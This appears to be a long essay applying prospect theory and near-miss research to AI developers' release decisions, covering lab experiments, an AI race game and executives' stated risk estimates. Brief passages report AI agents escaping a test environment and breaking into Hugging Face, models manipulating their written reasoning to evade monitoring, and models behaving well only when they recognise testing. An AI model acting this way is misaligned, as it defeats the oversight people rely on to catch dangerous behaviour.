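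A gap could remain even if people overweight rare events they have experienced, as long as they overweight rare events they have read about more. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 published analyses of decision weights that found underweighting after experience and 14 that found overweighting, with a few others in between or inconclusive. The analyses used very different methods, so the count alone doesn't settle which finding is right.

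Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to isolate each cause of the gap in a single experiment with 198 people. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards in two colours, with a different payoff for each colour. Some participants read the percentage of each colour. Others turned over all 40 cards, knew that they had seen the whole deck and had a record of it on the screen. Further groups did the same without the record, or without knowing that they had seen every card. A last group saw only 18 cards, which gave them a 55% chance of missing the rare colour if the deck contained a single card of it.

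The average gap was 9.35 points, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. Samples in which the rare colour appeared less often than in the deck were the only cause with a statistically significant effect of its own. People who saw the whole deck generally overweighted rare events, whether or not they had a record. There was weaker evidence that memory also contributed, since participants without the record gave some rare prizes less weight than participants who read the percentages did.

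Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's reanalysis of the 2004 experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Cubitt and colleagues, Fox and Hadar replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies the students had seen, and the usual overweighting of small probabilities then explained the choices fairly well. The evidence for overweighting after experience is less direct for losses, however, because the card experiment offered only gains, and the worst outcome in any of its gambles with a rare event was to win nothing.

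If these results carry over to losses, executives may still be averse to unlikely losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts, but underestimate their probability. If uneventful releases convinced a typical executive that a reported 0.1% chance of catastrophe was really 0.01%, the break-even factor would rise from 228 to about 1,370.

The form of the evidence could also matter. Klingebiel and Zhu compared people who drew a sample themselves, people who read a record of such a sample, and people who read an exact probability. Those who read the record gave small probabilities less weight than those who read the exact probability, and those who drew the sample gave them even less. Some of this difference is reasonable, because one success in five attempts doesn't prove that the chance of success is 20%. But a board that reads a list of past releases may respond less strongly to a small risk than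 one that reads only the estimated probability, even if its members weren't at the company for any of those releases.

### Twenty releases without a disaster

Suppose that every release carries an independent 1% chance of disaster. The chance that 20 releases in a row pass without one is

0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.82

A developer with 20 uneventful releases would therefore probably have the same record even if every release had been this dangerous. If each release has probability p of causing the rare event, a clean record is more likely than not after k releases as long as (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is greater than one half. Erev uses the same formula to calculate how large a sample can be and still probably miss a rare event.

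| Chance of disaster per release | Chance that 20 releases pass without one | Longest record that is more likely than not to be clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 98% | 692 releases |
| 1% | 82% | 68 releases |
| 5% | 36% | 13 releases |
| 10% | 12% | 6 releases |

A record of clean releases is stronger evidence for one level of risk over another the more likely it is under the first than under the second. Twenty clean releases are eight times as likely if the risk per release is 0.1% as if it is 10%, so they are good evidence against a 10% risk. But they are only 1.2 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. An executive who had thought 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should now raise the probability of 0.1% from 50% to 55%.

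Klingebiel and Zhu calculate how much can be learned from a sample by first assuming that every probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, an executive who had seen 20 clean releases would be only 19% confident that the risk was below 1%. Few people would start out so pessimistic about a software release. An executive who started out more optimistic would also end up more optimistic, but most of that optimism would come from the starting assumption rather than from the 20 releases.

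Counting other companies' releases helps a developer estimate its own risk if the releases are about equally dangerous. If each release had a 1% risk, 200 releases would all pass safely only 13% of the time. 200 safe releases would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a constant 1% risk, but the risk may not be constant if each model is more capable than the last.

Suppose the risk doubles with each release, and a developer that has made 20 releases faces a 1% risk on the next one. Its last three releases, starting with the most recent, then carried risks of 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, and the risks of all 20 add up to about 1%. The developer would have had about a 99% chance of a clean record so far, but its next release would be about as dangerous as all the previous ones combined. The release after that would carry a 2% risk.

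The risk could also fall over time if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. A long series of safe releases is likely under both possibilities, so the record doesn't help much in distinguishing them. Tests of the new model are more informative because they examine the system the company is about to release.

People may not allow enough for a growing danger. Erev cites experiments in which participants reacted too little to changes in their situation, and calls this a puzzle because people in stable settings often act as if the situation might be changing. A developer's executives would at least have an obvious reminder that their situation is changing, because they know that each new model is more capable.

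A clean record has a further weakness when the disaster would kill everyone, because nobody would be alive to look back on any other kind of record, however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this should reduce the confidence we take from a safe past.

### Near misses

A company should learn more from a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, than from an ordinary success, because a near miss reveals a way for things to go wrong. If luck alone prevented a disaster on three of 20 releases, the company has good reason to worry, even though its record still shows no disasters.

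Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers treat near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure on a space mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure. The result was particularly relevant to NASA, which had lost the space shuttle Challenger after earlier flights returned safely with similar damage.

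Dillon and Tinsley then examined how near misses affect people's own decisions. In a simulated mission, participants planned the daily operations of a Mars rover whose wheels could fail. In one version, all participants received the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about past near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants felt safer simply because they had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Some revision would be reasonable if the earlier missions showed that the equipment was tougher than expected. They concluded that near misses lowered the risk people felt without necessarily lowering the risk they would calculate. An AI executive could similarly repeat the safety team's estimate accurately while feeling that the real danger was smaller.

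The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, found a similar effect in decisions about insurance. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes how they asked about 100 people, some of them MBA students, whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. Some heard nothing about near misses, some heard about one in the previous year, and others heard about near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy the insurance. In a second experiment, about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, the effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

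The fourfold pattern predicts caution about unlikely losses, but a few lucky escapes can apparently weaken it. Professional experience may not prevent this. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports evidence that pilots judge close calls partly by how they turned out. A pilot who takes a bad risk and lands safely may then take it again.

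How people interpret a near miss can change its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience of such hazards.

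An AI company could describe the same incident in two ways. If a filter stops someone from getting help with a weapon, the company might record that the safeguard worked. But if the filter caught the request only because of an unusual spelling, the company could explain that a differently worded request would have got through. The second description is more likely to persuade an executive to delay the next release.

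However, emphasising the luck in a near miss may only cancel the false reassurance it gives. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, explains that people who saw a near miss as a lucky escape were more cautious than people who found it reassuring, but only about as cautious as people who had heard of no near miss.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. In *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, 298 people answered a questionnaire on this tendency, and their answers helped to predict how they would respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario. Design World describes a study of NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that project teams recognised more near misses when their leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project.

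## Experiments with managers, pay incentives and rivals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public who gambled alone. Executives at AI developers run companies, hold shares or options in them, and compete with other executives. In experiments that include these features, pay and competition seem to change risk-taking more than being an executive does.

### Executives and financial professionals

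List and Mason (2009), in *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, tested how chief executives choose between gambles with unlikely losses. They recruited 29 heads of coffee mills at an industry conference in Costa Rica and compared them with 101 students. The executives first earned at least $100 in other experiments, so they had money to lose. They then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. The gambles could cost them $80, $30 or nothing, and the chance of losing $80 was usually between 1% and 20%. The researchers drew one pair at random and played the chosen gamble for real money. Students faced the same odds, with stakes one-tenth as large.

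From these choices, List and Mason estimated what a typical executive would pay to make the $80 loss less likely. Turning a 5% chance of losing $80 into a 5% chance of losing $30 lowers the expected loss by $2.50, and the typical executive would pay $2.69. With a 10% chance, the same change lowers the expected loss by $5, but the executive would pay only $3.53. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates predict payments of about $4.20 and $6.50. By List and Mason's estimates, the executives were barely cautious about the smaller risk and not cautious at all about the larger one.

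The estimated payments for students are the same to the cent, although statistical tests showed that the two groups chose differently. The formula that converts choices into payments may therefore obscure some of the difference. When the chance of losing $80 was small, executives generally required less compensation than students to accept an increase in that chance. They became more cautious as the loss grew more likely. A sample of 29 executives from one industry is too limited to be conclusive, but the experiment gives no reason to think that executives are more careful than students about unlikely losses.

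The estimates also show no sign of the extra amount that cumulative prospect theory predicts people will pay to remove a danger completely. The typical executive would pay $1.35 to halve the 5% risk and about twice as much to remove it. But nearly every gamble included some chance of losing $80, so a preference for complete safety would have been hard to detect.

*Skewness seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2014) found that both students and mature executives made riskier choices when a gamble offered a small chance of a large gain. This matters for releases that could be either a huge success or a disaster. If each outcome has a 1% chance, the 1992 estimates imply that the possible gain must be about 1.7 times the possible loss to balance it, while a risk-neutral person would need only an equal gain.

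Private bankers and fund managers also behave broadly as prospect theory predicts, but they are less loss-averse than students usually are. A substantial minority look mainly at possible gains and largely ignore losses. An executive with that habit would give little weight to a possible catastrophe, however likely it was.

Some behaviour that looks like an attitude to risk may come from beliefs instead. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, which is called the disposition effect. A common explanation is that they become risk seeking after a loss. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* reports an experiment that measured the attitudes and beliefs of 237 financial professionals separately. The effect appeared in 34% of them and seemed to come mainly from drawing the wrong conclusions from new information. Similarly, an executive who continues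 with a troubled model may simply expect the trouble to pass.

### Pay in shares and options

Stock options protect their holders from losses, so they should encourage gambling. *Risk Taking of Executives under Different Incentive Contracts* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2013) measured how much, in an experiment where 96 students in Lyon played the executives. Most of them studied economics or business.

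Each student ran a company worth €100 for 15 rounds and chose between a safer and a riskier investment in each. The riskier one always had the lower expected value, so choosing it hurt shareholders on average. Half the students received 10% of their company's shares, which they had to keep until the end. The other half received five options every round. Each option let them buy a share, from the next round onwards, at the price on the day of the grant.

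| Pay | Choices of the riskier investment |
| --- | --- |
| Shares | 38% |
| Options, average | 49% |
| Options, when all earlier ones were profitable to use | 29% |
| Options, when the student held only newly granted ones | 42% |
| Options, when some earlier ones were profitable and others were not | 41% |
| Options, when no earlier ones were profitable to use | 72% |

Options raised risk-taking by about 11 percentage points on average, and almost all of the increase came from students whose earlier options were all worthless at the current share price. These students had nothing to lose from a further fall. Some of them may already have been keen gamblers, because students who had gambled and lost were more likely to end up with only worthless options.

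Students with shares chose the riskier investment less often when its disadvantage was larger, but the size of the disadvantage made no clear difference among students with options. Relative to their starting value, companies run by students with options ended up worth about 11 percentage points less than those run by students with shares.

Lefebvre and Vieider had measured each student's attitude to risk beforehand, so they could compare attitudes with incentives. Among students paid in shares, those who overweighted a small chance of winning and were risk seeking about losses chose the riskier investment 52% of the time, compared with 30% for those with neither tendency. But when no earlier options were profitable, students who overweighted small chances gambled slightly less often than the others (69% compared with 76%). Apparently, differences in attitude that clearly affect choices under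 other contracts can have little visible effect when the incentive is strong.

If the same is true at AI developers, the people with the strongest incentive to gamble may be those who received options just before their company's value fell. Long-serving staff with profitable options would have a reason to be careful. But the experiment didn't involve tail risk, since the riskier investments lost money fairly often. The contracts also differed in more than the type of pay, since students could cash in their options early but had to hold their shares to the end.

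Lefebvre and Vieider defend using students by pointing out that many future French chief executives will come from the same elite schools. They also cite a study in which professional traders showed a bias more strongly than students did, so experience doesn't reliably make people more careful.

### Falling behind in a contest

Competition can make a bad gamble worthwhile. Suppose two companies are competing for a prize, and one is 10 points behind with a single round left. The leader will add 10 points. The other company can also add 10 for certain, or it can gamble on a 20% chance of adding 25 points and an 80% chance of adding none. The gamble adds only 5 points on average, but it gives the company a 20% chance of winning, compared with no chance if it plays safe. A risk-neutral manager who cares only about the prize would gamble.

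*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews contest experiments that fit this reasoning. Participants often took more risk when it could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the reward. The results also varied with details such as whether participants had won earlier contests.

Prospect theory makes a similar prediction for a different reason, because someone who measures success against a rival sees being behind as a loss. An experiment with a prize for the winner can't easily separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to tell some participants that they were behind when their rank didn't affect their pay.

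### An AI race between pairs of players

The study's own experiment modelled the AI race as an online game. The main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs, each representing a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

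The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest received another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race because of their unsafe choices. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For example, a winner who had done so in a third of the rounds under a 60% maximum faced a 20% risk.

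The table shows expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, and how often players chose unsafe development.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, the other always safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 | 56% |
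| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 | 56% |

With a 10% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe development would do slightly better than two who always chose safe. With the higher maximums they would do much worse, but each player would still have an incentive to take a little risk. If both are safe in every round, each earns 59 points. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. Even under the 90% maximum, the chance of losing those points is only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99. Both a risk-neutral person and someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median attitudes would make the unsafe choice.

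The experimenters registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer unsafe choices under a 90% maximum than under a 60% one, and expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The experimenters added the 10% maximum later. Players chose unsafe development more often with this maximum. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in analyses that adjusted for players' backgrounds and for paired players' influence on each other. The groups were also quite different, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

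Risk attitudes did not predict choices, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters measured them by asking each player to pick one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Judging by the 1992 study, how people feel about even chances of a gain may reveal little about their attitude to an unlikely loss.

When the experimenters looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In another, which allowed for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the effect was much smaller and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect the general level of risk in a pair.

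The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the study's title suggests. The effect appeared only after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, and it was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

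The game's rules also gave trailing players a reason to be unsafe that was unrelated to fear of losing. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could earn an extra 1.4 points per round by playing unsafely, at no risk. A developer that is behind has no such protection if its model causes a catastrophe that affects everyone. The closest parallel is a company so near bankruptcy that limited liability shields it from most of the damage.

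The 10% group is the most relevant to release decisions, because one unsafe choice in nine rounds added only about 1.1 percentage points to a player's risk. The other groups faced substantial risks. Under the 90% maximum, a winner who was unsafe as often as the average player had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Each player bore all the risk of their own choices, and the players were online participants with a few pounds at stake, not people who develop AI.

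### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race, and the results depended heavily on the model. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33% and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, but very different behaviour can produce a similar average.

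Pham and colleagues sorted players' sequences of moves and positions into 11 common types. Human sequences fell into all 11, while those from Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. The best predictor of unsafe choices was a rival's last move for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

In races with three to five players, changing the instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. When the instructions did not describe the executive that GPT-5-nano represented, the model chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When they described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose unsafe development 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

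A model can also choose a plausible move without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected earnings. Larger models may well do better.

Human players did not follow the game's incentives closely either. Pham and colleagues report on a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. It predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People's choices changed far less as the risk rose. In the human study, the experimenters could match these choices better only by assuming a great deal of random behaviour.

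### From individuals to companies

Companies might behave differently from individual executives even if these experiments described the executives perfectly. *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* (Bromiley and Rau, 2022) points out that Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on individuals choosing between simple gambles with known odds. Groups of managers make most strategic decisions, and the proposals they see often describe a single expected outcome. Managers also rarely accept estimates of risk as given.

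Discussion can make a group more cautious or more daring than its members. Even without discussion, the way a group combines its members' views can matter more than their attitudes to risk. If each of five executives independently has a 70% chance of favouring delay, a majority vote delays the release 84% of the time. The figure is 99.8% if any one of them can insist on a delay, and 17% if all five must agree to it.

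Bromiley and Rau cite research suggesting that groups become more pessimistic when estimating the chance of failure, and more willing to take risks when choosing an acceptable level of risk. If so, a committee that discusses how likely a catastrophe is may be more cautious than one that discusses whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies can also have more than one reference point. Bromiley and Rau describe earlier work by James March and Zur Shapira in which managers switched their attention between reaching a target and keeping the company alive. An AI executive may want to release a model when thinking about a rival's lead, but hold it back when thinking about the company's survival. Prospect theory doesn't explain when people switch between reference points.

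Bromiley and Rau find that strategy researchers usually ignore prospect theory's weighting function and assume that companies below their targets seek risk. This is the same error as using the theory to explain a gamble on an unlikely disaster. In *Looking at prospect theory*, Bromiley (2010) adds that most company decisions involve both possible gains and possible losses. Loss aversion makes the theory predict strong caution in such decisions.

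Incentives can explain much of the same behaviour. Companies tend to punish managers for missing a target more than they reward them for far exceeding it, so a manager about to miss one may rationally gamble. Bromiley and Rau (2026), in *Prospect theory*, compare prospect theory with several competing theories, including the behavioural theory of the firm, in which companies take more risk when their results fall short of their aspirations.

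The best reply builds on Bromiley and Rau's concession that prospect theory may be useful when a single chief executive or founder makes the decision. Some AI developers come close to this. At Anthropic, for example, two executives make the final decision on most risk assessments. The objection that managers don't know the odds is also weaker against the 1992 version of the theory, which Tversky and Kahneman extended to events with unknown probabilities. The lack of a theory of reference points is still a serious problem, because how much caution prospect theory predicts depends on whether executives see delay as a loss.

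Researchers could also tell the effects of incentives and prospect theory apart more easily in release decisions than in most decisions that strategy researchers study, but only if they knew what the executives believed at the time. Both explanations often predict that a struggling company will gamble, but they can disagree when a release carries a small chance of catastrophe. The fourfold pattern then implies caution, while limited liability and a race for a prize favour release.

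## What executives and employees say about risk and delay

Executives and employees at AI developers have explained in public why they keep building systems they consider dangerous. Their statements are the most direct evidence of what they believe, although investors, regulators and rivals read them too. The statements are also hard to use in any test of the fourfold pattern, because older research suggests that executives often don't think in probabilities.

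### Taking risks and gambling

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared decision theory with the way executives think about risk. Managers responded little to estimates of probability and paid more attention to the size of a possible loss. They accepted taking risks as part of the job but distinguished it sharply from gambling. They did not see themselves as gamblers because they believed they could improve the odds rather than having to accept them.

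Shapira described something similar in a later book, which draws on a survey of about 700 managers. Executives imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and the need to stay in control strongly influenced their choices.

An executive who thinks this way may not act on the probability in a safety report. Suppose the reported chance of catastrophe is 1%, but the executive expects to reduce it to 0.01% after launch by monitoring the model and fixing problems as they appear. The break-even factor then rises from 39 to about 1,370. An outsider who knows only the 1% figure might mistake the executive's belief that the risk can be controlled for a willingness to gamble.

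In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. He thinks people were wrong to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he argued, the risks can become very small, though never zero. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has also called its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

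AI executives closely resemble March and Shapira's managers in what they say about gambling and control. They resemble them less on probability, since Amodei has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. But his warnings about specific dangers look more like the scenarios Shapira described. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives a size and a timeframe but no probability. Leaving it out may be honest, because nobody has a reliable estimate.

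Amodei also uses the belief that people can manage AI's dangers to argue for slowing down, though such a belief is usually a reason to go ahead. If the odds were fixed, a temporary delay would only postpone the same risk, so a delay makes AI safer only if people can use the time to change the odds.

### Whether builders can change the odds

Amodei is right that developers' choices affect the risk. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends partly on the model's safeguards and on who the developer allows to use it. When OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, it initially limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

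Some evidence also suggests progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dalrymple's new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

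It is much less clear that developers can make the risk very small at their current speed. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

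Developers also need to know whether their efforts to reduce risk have worked. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). If a model behaves well only during tests, a company could wrongly conclude that it has reduced a risk. Companies also have little control over their rivals' models, even if they fully control their own.

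Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* offers an explanation of how careful people can end up taking large risks. Decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and base their forecasts on their own plans, neglecting how similar plans turned out. Their forecasts are too optimistic, even though they may be too cautious about risk. An executive could therefore be averse to unlikely losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts, and still release a dangerous model because they expected too much of a safety plan.

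### Stated probabilities of catastrophe

Few executives put a number on the danger. Among staff, the clearest recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The New Voice of Ukraine later described this as a "nonzero chance", which leaves out how large the estimate was.

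Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, divides experts into those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes this remark, which is a critic's summary rather than a survey result. The table adds the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites.

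| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported in 2025 and 2026 | AI destroys humanity | None reported | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| David Dalrymple, UK research agency | January 2026 | AI causes human extinction, with no further progress on alignment | None reported | 5–8%, previously 40–50% |
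| AI researchers in surveys | Cited in 2026 | AI catastrophe in general | None reported | Median of 5–10% |
| Experts as Soares describes them | July 2026 | AI destroys civilisation | None reported | 2–20% in one camp, above 90% in the other |

These figures are hard to compare. Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely within ten years presumably thinks it is more likely over a century, so Hubinger may be more worried than a person who gives the same figure without a time limit. Destroying civilisation also doesn't necessarily mean killing everyone.

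None of these figures is the risk of releasing a single model. Suppose companies release 100 equally dangerous frontier models over the next decade, with a combined 10% chance of causing extinction. Each release would then carry a risk of about 0.1%, or about 0.3% if the combined risk were 25%. But the danger may be concentrated in a few of the most capable models. If one model accounted for nearly all of a 10% total risk, the risk of releasing it would be close to 10%.

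A catastrophe could also start before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Delaying a release does little to reduce this danger if the company keeps using the model internally.

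Confusing the risk from AI as a whole with the risk from a single release can reverse what the fourfold pattern predicts. People with the median attitudes from the 1992 study become risk seeking when the probability rises above about one in four, the top of Amodei's range. Dalrymple's old estimate falls in the risk-seeking range and his new one in the risk-averse range. But a release with a 0.1% risk is far below the turning point, however risky someone thinks AI as a whole is.

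Even at 25%, risk seeking would hardly explain why a company continues. If stopping meant a sure loss for an executive but removed the whole danger, the typical person would stop if extinction seemed slightly more than four times as bad as that loss. Most people would consider it far worse than that. An executive who accepts the 25% figure and still continues more likely thinks that stopping would not remove the danger, or that the benefits of continuing are enormous.

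Cumulative prospect theory suggests one way a high overall risk could weaken restraint. Suppose humanity faces a 25% risk because several companies are racing, and one company could lower it to 24% by delaying. The delay would reduce the decision weight by only about 0.007. Eliminating an isolated 1% risk would reduce it by 0.040, more than five times as much, although the probability falls by one percentage point in both cases. People who believe that disaster is fairly likely whatever they do may therefore see little point in reducing their own contribution to the risk.

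### Reasons for not slowing alone

The most common reason developers give for continuing is that their rivals would continue too. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies warned in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (AI research done largely by AI), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

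Nolan reports that companies want a neutral system that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

Amodei also worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if democracies stopped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this more strongly, telling reporters that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". If Bessent is right, delay is no longer a sure loss, because it too carries a small chance of a very large loss.

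A second tail risk can change the theory's prediction. Suppose release carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and delay brings a certain loss of 10. A risk-neutral executive has no preference, and one with typical attitudes delays. Now suppose delay also carries a 0.5% chance that a careless rival causes the same loss of 1,000. The risk-neutral executive now prefers release, and the typical executive slightly prefers it too, because he or she also overweights the small chance of a disaster caused by the rival. The argument about rivals can therefore favor release even for people who don't like gambling, but it depends on the 0.5% estimate, which is as hard to verify as the risk from the company's own model.

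The benefits lost to delay are another reason to continue. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone with that experience, delay means deaths as well as lost revenue.

Pachocki thinks defence is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming very good at breaking into computers, and defenders will need powerful AI to protect important infrastructure from them. Much of the progress on alignment has also come from working with more advanced models. But Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes.

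Amodei also argues that a leading company has more influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to lead, but it could be tested by checking whether rivals adopt a practice after losing recruits over it. Amodei says that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have given it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. But the essay gives no figures, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

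### Reasons for slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for changing position on speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. Amodei thinks that more capable agents that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe, and that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to them. In the terms of the near-miss experiments, Amodei treats the incident as a disaster that almost happened.

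Amodei also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. A pause then would have made little sense, in his view, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers could learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Pachocki similarly thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards, and writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed". That promise goes further than the employee letter, but it lets OpenAI decide when holding back is needed.

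*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough is difficult, and people who agree on the principle can still disagree about every actual model.

The signatories of the 2026 letter had the same kind of disagreement, which The Decoder also noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei and Pachocki signed. So did Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" and wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

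Mowshowitz gives the number of signatories as 1,224. Andrew Trask counted them on the day the letter appeared and, using LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, estimated that they included about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages don't measure how many employees shared the concern, since the count was early and many people don't sign open letters. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of those 267 may have worried about their careers, though others may just have wanted privacy.

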